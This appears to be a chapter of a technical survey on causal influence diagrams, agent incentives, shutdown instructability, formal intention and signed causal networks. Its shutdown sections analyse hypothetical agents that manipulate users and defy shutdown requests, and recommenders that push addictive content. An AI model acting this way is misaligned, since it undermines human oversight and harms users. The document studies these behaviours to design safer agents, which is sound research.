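This must hold for every decision $d$, every alternative value $a'$, and every combination of observations and attribute that can occur. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a model with one decision, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the model has a response incentive on that attribute.

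The theorem doesn't identify who gains from the unfairness. Suppose race fully determines which of two schools an applicant attends. Students from the first school average 70 at university and those from the second average 60, and the most accurate prediction for each applicant is her school's average. Changing an applicant's race so that she attends the second school then lowers her predicted grade by 10 points. If the schools' averages were swapped, the same change would raise her predicted grade by 10 points. If the averages were 65 and 64.9, the change would lower it by 0.1 points. All three models have the response incentive and a counterfactually unfair optimal predictor.

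For some purposes, the direction and size of a response don't matter. Counterfactual fairness rules out any response, so a test for whether there is an incentive to respond suits it well. The remedy that Everitt and colleagues propose doesn't depend on direction or size either. If the university stops giving the predictor the applicant's high school, no path remains from race to the prediction. But they warn that race, which added no information about grades when the predictor had the high school, becomes informative without it. The predictor would then use race if another input revealed it.

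We want an agent to respond to a shutdown button by shutting down. A diagram can prove at most that the agent has no incentive to respond to the button. If the diagram contains the path that such an incentive requires, the designers still don't know whether the agent will obey.

### Causal mechanism design

Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in a 2023 post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, writing that graphical analysis can make only a "binary distinction" between an incentive to respond and no incentive. In their example, Mr Jones sees the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived, then decides whether to water his lawn. The diagram shows that he could have reason to respond to the forecast but not to the newspaper. Working out that he will water more when the forecast is sunny requires some knowledge of lawns.

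They proposed a finer analysis, which they called causal mechanism design, of when an agent will respond appropriately. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, applied the idea to settings with several agents. Their enlarged diagram adds nodes for each variable's probabilities and each agent's decision rule, with arrows showing which of these matter to which decision rule. They use the diagram for qualitative design goals, which use its structure, and quantitative design goals, which use taxes and rewards.

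One of their examples shows why the quantitative part is needed. A worker, who may be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to get a degree. A firm then decides whether to hire him, knowing only whether he has one. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and a degree subtracts 1 if he is hard-working and 2 if he is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

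If the firm hired only graduates, both types would get the degree, with a net gain of 4 for hard workers and 3 for lazy ones, so the degree would reveal nothing about the worker. With a fee of 3.5 for the degree, hard workers would still gain 0.5 by getting it, but lazy ones would lose 0.5. There is then an equilibrium in which only hard workers get degrees and the firm hires exactly those who have one. The fee makes the degree a reliable signal without adding or removing any arrow. But the designer has to know what the degree and the job are worth to each type of worker in order to set the fee.

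Carey reaches a similar conclusion in his thesis. He writes that much of the behaviour we care about may depend on "the precise response of one variable to another" and not just on whether there is an effect. He recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing the concepts first and then looking for uses. He gives his work on shutdown as an example.

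### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) study shutdown problems (also called shutdown games in Carey's thesis), in which an agent makes two decisions. The first can affect whether the user asks for a shutdown, and the second comes after the request and can affect whether the system shuts down. Let $B=1$ denote a request, $S=1$ a shutdown and $W$ the user's own utility, with 0 as a neutral level. (The paper codes requests and shutdowns as 0, but using 1 matches the button.) $S$ is separate from the agent's second decision because the agent might earlier have created other programs that keep running, and the system counts as shut down only if they stop too.

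The running example is a chatbot. Half its users value talking to it and half do not. Keeping it running is worth $+1$ to a user who values the conversation and $-1$ to one who doesn't, and shutting it down is worth 0 to both. Without manipulation, users ask for a shutdown exactly when they don't value the conversation, but the chatbot can manipulate them into asking exactly when they do value it.

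Carey and Everitt compare two policies. Under "respect-obey", the chatbot leaves users alone and does what they ask. Under "manipulate-invert", it manipulates them and then does the opposite of what they ask. Both policies keep the chatbot running for users who value it and shut it down for the rest, so both give users an average utility of $\tfrac12$, the best possible.

An agent that maximised the user's utility could therefore choose either policy. Every optimal policy responds to the request, but one obeys it and the other defies it. The response incentive also failed to distinguish the two button agents, but those had different utility functions. Here it fails to distinguish obeying from defying within a single model, even though we know every number in the model and the agent's goal is the user's.

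Three conditions rule out the second policy:

- Obedience: if somebody requests a shutdown, the system shuts down, $P^\pi(S=1 \mid do(B=1)) = 1$.
- Vigilance: the user requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would be better off with one. That is, if $\mathbb{E}^\pi[W \mid \mathbf{pa}^B] < \mathbb{E}^\pi[W_{S=1} \mid \mathbf{pa}^B]$, then $B=1$. The agent's policy must ensure this with probability 1.
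- Caution: a shutdown would not leave the user below the neutral level on average, $\mathbb{E}^\pi[W_{S=1}] \geq 0$.

Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable, and they prove that it gives the user an expected utility of at least 0. When the user would be better off with a shutdown, a vigilant user asks for one and an obedient agent complies, so she gets the utility of a shutdown. In all other situations, she gets at least that much. Her expected utility is therefore at least what it would be if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that this is not negative.

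The conditions depend on details that the graph's arrows don't show. Obedience requires a particular response to a request, whereas a response incentive requires only that the decision changes. Vigilance and caution involve comparing amounts of the user's utility, so they also depend on what she values.

Caution is needed because an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would be a disaster, and a vigilant user would then have no reason to ask. Vigilance does not rule out all manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while also manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant user might still prefer to let it run. The manipulate-invert policy also satisfies vigilance, because it always shuts down when the user would want it to, and it fails only the obedience condition.

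That failure matters if the user changes her mind. Suppose she comes to care only about having her requests followed. Manipulate-invert never follows them, so she would do better with a chatbot that was switched off. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, under every change in the user's values and behaviour that doesn't undermine her vigilance, she does at least as well with the agent as with a shutdown.

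### Which algorithms meet the conditions

Carey and Everitt analyse three existing proposals and add one of their own:

| Algorithm | What the agent does | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Maximises a reward with a compensating payment, so that a request costs it nothing | Caution, vigilance and obedience to requests that actually occur | Indifference leaves the user vigilant; the agent can still shut down whatever it did earlier; shutting down is harmless |
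| Causal indifference | Prepares for a world with a request and a world without one, ignoring its own influence on which occurs | All three conditions | The resulting policy ensures vigilance and is cautious; some policy is obedient |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Maximises the user's own utility, which it infers from her behaviour | Shuts down when it should, but may defy requests | It knows her values and what she has observed; it controls the shutdown; she never asks needlessly |
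| Constrained optimisation | Maximises any reward, subject to the three conditions | All three conditions | Some policy meets the conditions, and the agent can evaluate them |

Much depends on the assumptions. Both indifference methods remove the agent's instrumental control incentive on the shutdown request, so it has nothing to gain by preventing a request. But an appendix to Carey's thesis describes an agent whose ordinary reward includes a bonus for manipulating the user. Under either method, the agent manipulates her to collect the bonus, and as a side effect she sometimes fails to request a shutdown that she would want. The agent obeys every request it receives, but the user is not vigilant.

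For cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the same appendix describes a user who prefers one of three actions and reports her preference to the agent. Manipulating her increases the payoff but distorts her report, shifting it by one place in one model and by two in another. The agent manipulates her and then corrects for whichever shift it thinks is more likely. If it has the wrong model, it picks the wrong action every time. If it left her alone and followed her report, it would pick the right action in both models.

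Constrained optimisation meets the conditions by construction, but the agent needs the user's true utility function to evaluate vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and that designers wanted a shutdown button partly because they might get the function wrong.

They suggest some approximations. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan to help the user stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could make an agent more cautious without exact knowledge of her values. But they expect some existing methods to fall short, because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1. Obedience doesn't depend on the user's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Shutdown is hard to define for a system that runs an electricity network, where an abrupt stop could be dangerous,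 or for one that has handed its work to other agents.

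## Intention and impact: separating means from side effects

The recommender with $(a,b) = (2,-1)$ makes its users happier, even though this lowers its earnings. A control incentive can't distinguish an effect that the agent puts up with from one that it acts to bring about. In everyday speech, the agent intends only the second. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn that distinction into a definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

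In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure of the insurance money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. He would still want to burn the garage if Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

The definition builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018). *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* discusses a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops short of the five only because it hits the man. Most people find it less acceptable to pull the lever in the variant. The guarantee test also separates the two cases.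 If the trolley were certain to hit the man on the loop whatever anyone did, it would stop there and nobody would need to pull the lever, so a person who pulls it intends the collision. In the original case, the five would still need saving even if the man's death were guaranteed, so a person who pulls the lever to save them doesn't intend his death.

Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends. Somebody who blows up a plane for the insurance indirectly intends to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent.

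### From the idea to a definition

An agent can have several reasons for one action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to persuade her. Suppose each is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating leaves her 3 ahead. If she kept her money and were guaranteed one benefit anyway, she would have only 2, but with any two guaranteed she would have 4. Ward and colleagues therefore allow the guarantee to cover a set of outcomes, provided that no smaller set would make the alternative at least as good as the action. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because the guarantee works just as well without it.

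Chance is the other complication. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die otherwise. The operation succeeds one time in ten, and the robot gets 1 if the patient lives and 0 if she dies, so operating has an expected value of 0.1. Withholding surgery would have the same expected value if she were guaranteed to live in exactly those settings of the exogenous variables where the operation would have saved her. The robot therefore intends her survival in those settings. It doesn't intend her death in the other settings, because guaranteeing her death there would not make withholding surgery any better.

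Now for the formal version. The agent follows a policy $\pi$, and we compare it with an alternative $\hat\pi$ from a reference set of policies that the agent could have followed. Choose a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ and, for each variable in it, a set of settings in which to guarantee its outcome. Call this whole collection of settings $W$. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable $O$ in setting $\varepsilon$ if $O$ belongs to $\mathbf{Y}$, $\varepsilon$ is among the settings chosen for $O$, and

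$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid W}}\big],$$

while no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality. On the right, the agent follows $\hat\pi$, but in the chosen settings each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$.

The model here represents the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. Ward and colleagues use a case familiar to philosophers, in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle and is so nervous on the drive that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. Conversely, a recommender that believes $H = D$ when in fact $H = -D$ can intend to make its users happier but make them miserable.

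### What was wrong with the earlier definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish intending to influence a variable from intending to bring about a particular outcome. As Ward and colleagues restate it, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the variable, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no other possible outcome would give it higher expected utility.

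The last condition can misidentify what an agent intends. Suppose a video recommender gets its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens, but it has no way to make the user fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends the user to leave the app on while asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. The definition also implies that the recommender doesn't intend the ordinary watching it causes by choosing suitable videos.

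The newer definition reverses both verdicts. The recommender's choice makes no difference in settings where the user falls asleep, so a minimal guarantee never includes those settings. More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model.

### What the recommender intends

Let the alternative be the default posts, $D = 0$. If the recommender showed those but wellbeing kept the value $D^*$ that the optimal tone gives it, engagement would be $bD^*$. The optimal tone itself earns $(a+b)D^*$. The recommender therefore intends that level of wellbeing if $bD^* \geq (a+b)D^*$, which simplifies to

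$$aD^* \leq 0.$$

(This assumes $a + b \neq 0$, since otherwise the default posts are already just as good and nothing needs guaranteeing.)

At $(0,1)$ both sides of the comparison are 1, so the agent intends $H = +1$. At $(0,-1)$ both sides are again 1, so the agent intends $H = -1$. Because intention picks out a particular outcome, it separates these two recommenders, which the control incentive couldn't do. The formula doesn't use an order on the values of $H$, but once we know which value the agent intends, we can compare it with the default.

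At $(2,-1)$ and $(-2,1)$, default posts would earn $-1$ if wellbeing were kept at its actual level, while the optimal tone earns 1. In both cases the agent doesn't intend the change in wellbeing, but accepts the loss it causes in order to use the tone it prefers. At $(1,0)$, default posts would earn 0 under the same condition, while the optimal tone earns 1. The rise in wellbeing is a side effect that doesn't reduce what the agent earns.

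These results are what we wanted, but the result for $(1,1)$ is not. There, constructive posts earn 1 directly and 1 through wellbeing, for a total of 2. Default posts would earn only 1 if wellbeing were kept at $+1$. Under the definition, the agent therefore doesn't intend to make its users happier, even though half its earnings come from doing so.

Guaranteeing several outcomes at once was meant to handle cases like this, but our diagram has no node for the agent's other reason to choose constructive posts. Suppose we add a node, $C$, for the curiosity that constructive posts arouse, with $C = D$ and $U = aC + bH$. Guaranteeing both curiosity and wellbeing now makes the default posts as good as the constructive ones, but guaranteeing only one of the two doesn't. The agent now intends both, although we have only described the same feed in more detail.

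With the extra node, the recommender intends the level of wellbeing exactly when $bD^* > 0$, that is, when it moves wellbeing in the direction that increases its utility. When the alternative is the default posts, this condition matches the stricter version of the control incentive, which has $>$ in place of $\neq$.

Carey calls this kind of intention additive, because it gives the alternative policy an influence it lacked, and he defines a subtractive kind as well. There the question is whether the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would do no better than an inferior policy $\pi'$ if it lost its influence on a minimal set of variables $\mathbf{Z}$:

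$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi'}}] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U].$$

Additive and subtractive intent can differ. Suppose curiosity adds 1 unit to engagement, and wellbeing adds another 1, but only in users who are already curious. Default posts would need both curiosity and wellbeing to match the 2 units that constructive posts earn, so the agent has additive intent to influence wellbeing. But the agent would still earn 1 unit without its influence on wellbeing, while it would earn nothing without its influence on curiosity, so it has subtractive intent to influence only curiosity.

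### An intended outcome can point the wrong way

The choice of alternative matters more than it appears to in the running example. Suppose a feed can show zero, one or two adverts on a page, causing annoyance of 0, 1 or 5. Its utility is 3 per advert minus the annoyance, which gives 0, 2 and 1, so it shows one advert.

Compared with showing no adverts, the annoyance is an accepted side effect, because a page with no adverts but an annoyance of 1 would earn $-1$. Compared with showing two, the feed intends an annoyance of 1, because two adverts with so little annoyance would earn 5. Ward and colleagues' definition requires only one suitable alternative in the reference set, so if the set contains both alternatives, the feed intentionally causes an annoyance of 1. Yet the feed is holding annoyance down from 5, not trying to annoy people. To read a direction from an intention, we have to use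 the baseline as the alternative.

Even then, the intended outcome need not be the usual one. Suppose a risky new format has one chance in ten of raising wellbeing $H$ to $+1$ and otherwise lowers it to $-1$. Engagement is 100 if wellbeing reaches $+1$ and 0 otherwise. The agent adopts the format and earns 10 on average. By the same reasoning as with the surgeon, it intends $H = +1$ in the settings where wellbeing rises and doesn't intend the falls in the others. But average wellbeing is $-0.8$, below the default of 0. An agent that intends only to raise wellbeing can therefore lower it on average, and we have to calculate $\mathbb{E}_\pi[H]$ to find this out, because the agent's intentions don't show it.

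### The same test on the graph

A diagram is compatible with an agent intentionally causing an outcome of $X$ exactly when it passes the path test for a control incentive on $X$. Ward and colleagues prove that this test is sound and complete for their definition of intention, and Carey extends the result to subtractive intent. By the relabelling argument, if an agent intends the highest value of an ordinary variable in one model, it intends the lowest in another model with the same diagram.

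Ward and colleagues regard the shared criterion as a key result showing that intention corresponds to instrumental goals. But at $(2,-1)$ and $(-2,1)$, the agent has a control incentive on wellbeing and doesn't intend the change. An auditor who has only the diagram learns no more about intention than about control.

### Two policies, equally good

Knowing the whole model may not be enough either. In Ward and colleagues' main example, a user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches if the content matches the preference or is addictive, and the recommender gets 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

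A helpful policy always matches the user's preference, and a manipulative policy always shows addictive content. Both earn 1, the maximum, as do two mixed policies that each show addictive content only to fans of one genre. Since all four policies are optimal, we can't predict whether users will get what they like, even though we know every function and probability here. Likewise, optimality doesn't determine whether the chatbot obeys its users or manipulates and defies them.

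Intention doesn't distinguish the manipulative policy from the helpful one, because the recommender intends the user to watch under both. A technical problem also arises if the helpful policy counts as an alternative to the manipulative one. That policy is just as good even without a guarantee that the user watches, so the agent seems to intend nothing. Carey avoids this by explicitly requiring the alternative to be worse.

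A small change would break an exact tie. If addictive content earned 1% more, only the manipulative policy would be optimal, and if 1% of users resisted it, only the helpful one would be. But a training process that stops within 1% of the best possible score could still end with either policy in both cases. Finding out which policy a system follows requires looking at what it shows people.

### Impact incentives

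Side effects can matter as much as intended effects. A recommender may change its users' preferences simply because the most persuasive videos are also the ones they would have clicked on anyway. Carey's thesis covers such cases with the impact incentive, which ignores the agent's reasons and compares a variable with its value under a baseline policy $\pi'$. Given a distance function $\delta$ and a threshold $c$, a model has an impact incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

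$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(X^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, X^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c$$

for some setting $\varepsilon$, where $X^\pi$ is the value of $X$ under $\pi$.

If the recommender's baseline is the default posts and the distance is $|h - h'|$, wellbeing ends up at a distance of 1 from the baseline whenever $a + b \neq 0$. For any threshold below 1, all six settings considered earlier have an impact incentive on wellbeing, including $(1,0)$, which has no control incentive.

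The impact incentive has a size but no sign because it is measured as a distance, which is zero between equal values and positive otherwise. A rise of one unit in wellbeing therefore counts the same as a fall of one unit. The size measures how far wellbeing moves, not how much the agent cares about it, and is the same at $(0, 0.001)$ as at $(0,1)$.

The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is also easier to meet than the one for a control incentive. A diagram admits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if both $X$ and some utility node are downstream of the decision. No path from the decision to utility has to run through $X$, so deleting the arrow $H \to U$ from the recommender's diagram rules out a control incentive on wellbeing but not an impact incentive.

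Designers can try to limit impact by subtracting a penalty, called an impact measure, from the agent's utility. With a penalty of $\lambda|H|$, the recommender maximises $(a+b)D - \lambda|D|$. At both $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, it keeps its usual tone if $\lambda < 1$ and switches to the default posts if $\lambda > 1$. A penalty large enough to stop one recommender from making its users miserable also stops the other from making them happier.

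As Carey points out, the penalty also creates a control incentive on the variable it protects. At $(1,0)$ the agent had no incentive to control wellbeing, but with $\lambda = 2$ it shows the default posts to keep wellbeing at 0. Carey thinks this is appropriate when designers know what value a variable should keep. For instance, they might want a recommender to counteract content creators who push users towards political extremism.

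The distance is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same users would have felt under the baseline. Carey suggests instead comparing the variable's distribution under each policy, which experiments can measure. This comparison loses some information about individuals. If half the users would have been at $+1$ and half at $-1$ under the baseline, a policy that swapped the two groups would move everybody by two units but leave the distribution unchanged.

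To get a sign, we have to say which outcomes are bad. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do this in their degree of blameworthiness, which starts from how much more likely an action makes a bad outcome than an alternative would:

$$\max\big(0,\ \Pr(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - \Pr(\text{outcome} \mid \text{alternative})\big).$$

They reduce the blameworthiness score if the alternative would have cost the agent more. In one of their examples, six people will die if nobody acts, and pulling a lever cuts the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2 but doesn't help the other five. Before any reduction for cost, a bystander who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the others. If the bad outcome is wellbeing below the default, inflammatory posts score 1 compared with the default posts, and constructive posts score 0. The scores are the same at $(-2,1)$, where the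 agent doesn't intend the harm.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

An AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Let $\Gamma$ be a rule, called a policy oracle, that gives the policy the agent adopts under each possible intervention on its environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing it changes the policy,

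$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid W}}),$$

with the same requirement that the guarantee be minimal. The tester doesn't need to know the agent's utility function.

This agrees with the first definition under two conditions. The agent must choose an optimal policy under every intervention and abandon its original policy whenever an alternative becomes equally good. The recommender at $(0,1)$ shows why the second condition matters. Once we guarantee $H = +1$, every tone earns 1. If the system keeps showing constructive posts because it has no reason to change, the test misses the system's intention.

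The test could still distinguish $(0,1)$ from $(2,-1)$ and $(1,0)$, even though ordinary records can't, because only at $(0,1)$ could guaranteeing wellbeing lead an optimal agent to change its tone. But our recommender observes nothing, so a tester would have to retrain it with wellbeing held fixed.

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so they conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin. They concede that checking every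 minimal set of outcomes is infeasible. The first result shows only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for heading right.

They also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by editing its prompts to guarantee an outcome, and counted a reply as a change of policy if its meaning changed:

| Scenario | First reply | Edit to the prompt | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | Call for emergency help and don't self-treat | An ambulance is already on the way | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
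| GPT-4 has the goal of making the user say "banana" | Hints at a long yellow fruit | The user suggests a banana | Agrees and stops hinting |
| The same goal | Hints at a long yellow fruit | The user suggests an apple | Keeps hinting at a banana |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | Translates them | The user already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses |

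On this evidence, Ward and colleagues say that GPT-4 intended the heart patient to seek medical attention, and intended the other user to say "banana" but not "apple". In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, moved on to "banana". They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the intermediate step too.

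Ward and colleagues present these demonstrations as individual transcripts, without repeated trials or success rates, so we can't tell how often GPT-4 would have changed its reply without any edit. The banana results are the most persuasive because the apple edit serves as a control, showing that the model didn't just react to any mention of fruit.

The C-4 result shows how the test can go wrong. Taken literally, it means that GPT-4 intended the user to know how to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the edit named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the edit changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In that case, they say, it may have intended to inform the user.

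*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) addresses the general problem behind this ambiguity. To draw conclusions from a causal model, we need an explicit account of which real actions correspond to which interventions in the model. For language models, that account has to specify which other attributes an action may affect. Adding the C-4 sentence to the prompt is a real action that both stipulates what the user knows and reveals what the instructions are for. A tester could separate the two by adding a sentence that names the explosive without claiming that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused then, its refusal would not be evidence that it had intended to teach anyone.

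## Adding signs to the arrows

The simplest way to add direction to a causal influence diagram is to write a plus or a minus on each arrow. A plus on $D \to H$ means that more constructive posts make users feel better, but doesn't specify how much better. This blocks the relabelling proof, which built its second model by reversing the effect of $D$ on $H$. Developers can often guess the sign of an effect even when they can't guess its size. Signs are sometimes enough to determine whether an agent raises or lowers $H$, but not when the decision affects the agent's utility along two paths with opposite effects.

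### What a plus sign means

Michael Wellman set out the theory of signed networks in *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990) so that a planner could draw sensible conclusions about actions before anyone had supplied probabilities. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 2013; an early conference paper that went online only later) starts with variables that are either true or false. For these, $A$ positively influences $B$ if $B$ is at least as likely to be true when $A$ is true as when $A$ is false, whatever the values of the other variables.

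For variables with more than two values, Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, first presented in 1998, give the general definition. Let $F(z \mid x, y)$ be the probability that $Z$ is at most $z$ when $X = x$ and $Z$'s other parents have the values $y$. Then $X$ positively influences $Z$ if, for every $y$ and every $z$,

$$x \leq x' \;\Rightarrow\; F(z \mid x', y) \leq F(z \mid x, y).$$

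A plus sign on the arrow from $X$ to $Z$ means that raising $X$ never makes low values of $Z$ more likely, wherever we draw the line between low and high. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. A minus sign means that raising $X$ never makes low values of $Z$ less likely, and a question mark means that neither sign applies or that nobody knows which does. An arrow into a utility node gets a plus if raising the variable it comes from never lowers utility.

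In the recommender, $H$ might follow any of 27 functions. A plus on $D \to H$ narrows these to ten: the seven that rise without falling and the three constant ones. Another ten functions, which rise on one step and fall on the other, get a question mark.

If a plus meant only that $Z$ rises on average, the signs could mislead us. The risky format described earlier lowers average wellbeing from 0 to $-0.8$, and engagement is higher when wellbeing is higher. A minus followed by a plus suggests that engagement should fall, but it rises from 0 to 10, because only the best level of wellbeing produces any engagement. Under the definition by dominance, the arrow from format to wellbeing gets a question mark, because the risky format makes both the worst and the best levels of wellbeing more likely. VanderWeele and Robins (2009) note in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*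 that Wellman showed we need dominance to pass signs from one arrow to the next.

### Multiplying and adding signs

To find the sign of a path, we multiply the signs of its arrows. Wellman's argument is short for a chain $A \to B \to C$ of true-or-false variables. With everything else fixed,

$$\Pr(C \mid A) - \Pr(C \mid \bar A) = \big[\Pr(B \mid A) - \Pr(B \mid \bar A)\big]\,\big[\Pr(C \mid B) - \Pr(C \mid \bar B)\big],$$

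where a bar means "false". If both arrows are positive, neither bracket is negative, so neither is their product. If several paths connect the same two variables, we add the signs of the paths.

| Two signs | Multiplied along a path | Added across two paths |
|---|---|---|
| $+$ and $+$ | $+$ | $+$ |
| $-$ and $-$ | $+$ | $-$ |
| $+$ and $-$ | $-$ | ? |
| $0$ and $+$ | $0$ | $+$ |
| $0$ and $-$ | $0$ | $-$ |
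| ? and $+$, or ? and $-$ | ? | ? |
| ? and $0$ | $0$ | ? |

Liu and Wellman give the example of a flu shot, which makes flu less likely but pain more likely. Both flu and pain reduce wellbeing. The path through flu is positive because it has two negative arrows, and the path through pain is negative, so the sign of the shot's total effect on wellbeing is ambiguous and is written as a question mark. If this effect matters to a later decision, such as whether to see a doctor, the sign there is also ambiguous.

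Signs can still rule out bad strategies. In Wellman's main example, a doctor may test a patient for a disease and may treat him. The treatment makes a cure more likely but can have side effects, and the test can cause complications. Combining the choice of whether to test with each possible rule for treating gives eight strategies. Testing and then ignoring the result is worse than making the same treatment choice without the test, because the test adds a risk of complications without changing the treatment.

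Testing and then treating only patients who test negative is harder to rule out. Suppose the doctor instead skips the test and treats patients at random, with the same probability that a sick patient would have tested negative. Sick patients then get treatment as often as before, healthy ones get it no more often, and nobody faces the test's risks. The doctor needs numbers to choose between the three remaining strategies: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat if the result is positive.

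### Signs on causal diagrams

VanderWeele and Robins added signs to Pearl's causal diagrams. They say that $A$ has a positive monotonic effect on $Y$ if raising $A$ never lowers $Y$, whatever the values of $Y$'s other parents and the exogenous variables. A weak monotonic effect concerns only probabilities, and for a parent and child it is equivalent to Wellman's positive influence.

Suppose the default posts leave half the users at $+1$ and half at $-1$, and constructive posts leave 60% at $+1$ and 40% at $-1$. That is a weak positive effect. It could mean that a tenth of the users feel better and nobody feels worse, or that half feel better and 40% feel worse. Only the first is a positive monotonic effect, and we can't tell which is true because each user sees only one feed at a time. In a plain diagram, the gains and losses could even balance, because an arrow requires only that the cause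 affect at least one individual (Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto, 2020, *Causal Diagrams*).

The weak version is enough to predict the direction in which averages change. VanderWeele and Robins consider a variable $A$ and an outcome $Y$ for which every directed path from $A$ to $Y$ is positive. They hold fixed some variables, none of them downstream of $A$, that block every back-door path, which is any path that starts with an arrow pointing into $A$. They prove that the average of $Y$ then never falls as $A$ rises, and neither does the probability that $Y$ exceeds any given level. *Signed directed acyclic graphs for causal inference* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2010) connects signs to the effects of interventions and to covariances. It shows that, with suitable signs, an investigator can sometimes conclude that a causal effect exists even without data on a confounding variable.

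A plus sign may not hold when we read the arrow backwards. *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks* (Carter, 2022) shows that researchers had long assumed it would, and that their standard algorithms relied on this assumption. In Carter's example, a tank's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A probe usually shows the exact temperature, but a fault occasionally makes it show a random number between 5 and 10. The temperature positively influences the reading, but a reading of 4.9 guarantees that the tank is at 4.9, while a reading of 9 leaves a small chance that it is below 4. A higher reading can therefore make a temperature below 4 more likely. The problem disappears if both variables have only two values. Otherwise, someone who monitors users through a satisfaction score can't infer from the sign alone that a higher score makes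 low wellbeing less likely.

### When the signs agree

Suppose every directed path from the decision to a utility node is positive, and so is every directed path from the decision to $H$. Every back-door path leaves $D$ through something the agent observes, so holding the agent's observations fixed blocks them all. By VanderWeele and Robins's result, in any decision context,

$$d \leq d' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[U_d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \leq \mathbb{E}[U_{d'} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \ \text{ and } \ \mathbb{E}[H_d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \leq \mathbb{E}[H_{d'} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

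Any decision that earns the agent more than the baseline must therefore be higher than the baseline, and a higher decision can't lower average $H$. So unless the baseline is optimal, every optimal policy leaves average $H$ at or above its baseline level. Average $H$ may stay the same because a plus sign also covers the case of no effect. If the decision's paths to utility are negative instead, the agent chooses lower decisions, and average $H$ can't rise. In general, we find the direction of $H$ by multiplying the sign of the decision's effect on utility by the sign of its effect on $H$.

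Adding signs to the arrows distinguishes the $(0,1)$ recommender, which makes its users happier, from the $(0,-1)$ recommender, which makes them miserable. If $D \to H$ has a plus sign, wellbeing rises whenever $a$ and $b$ are both positive and falls whenever both are negative.

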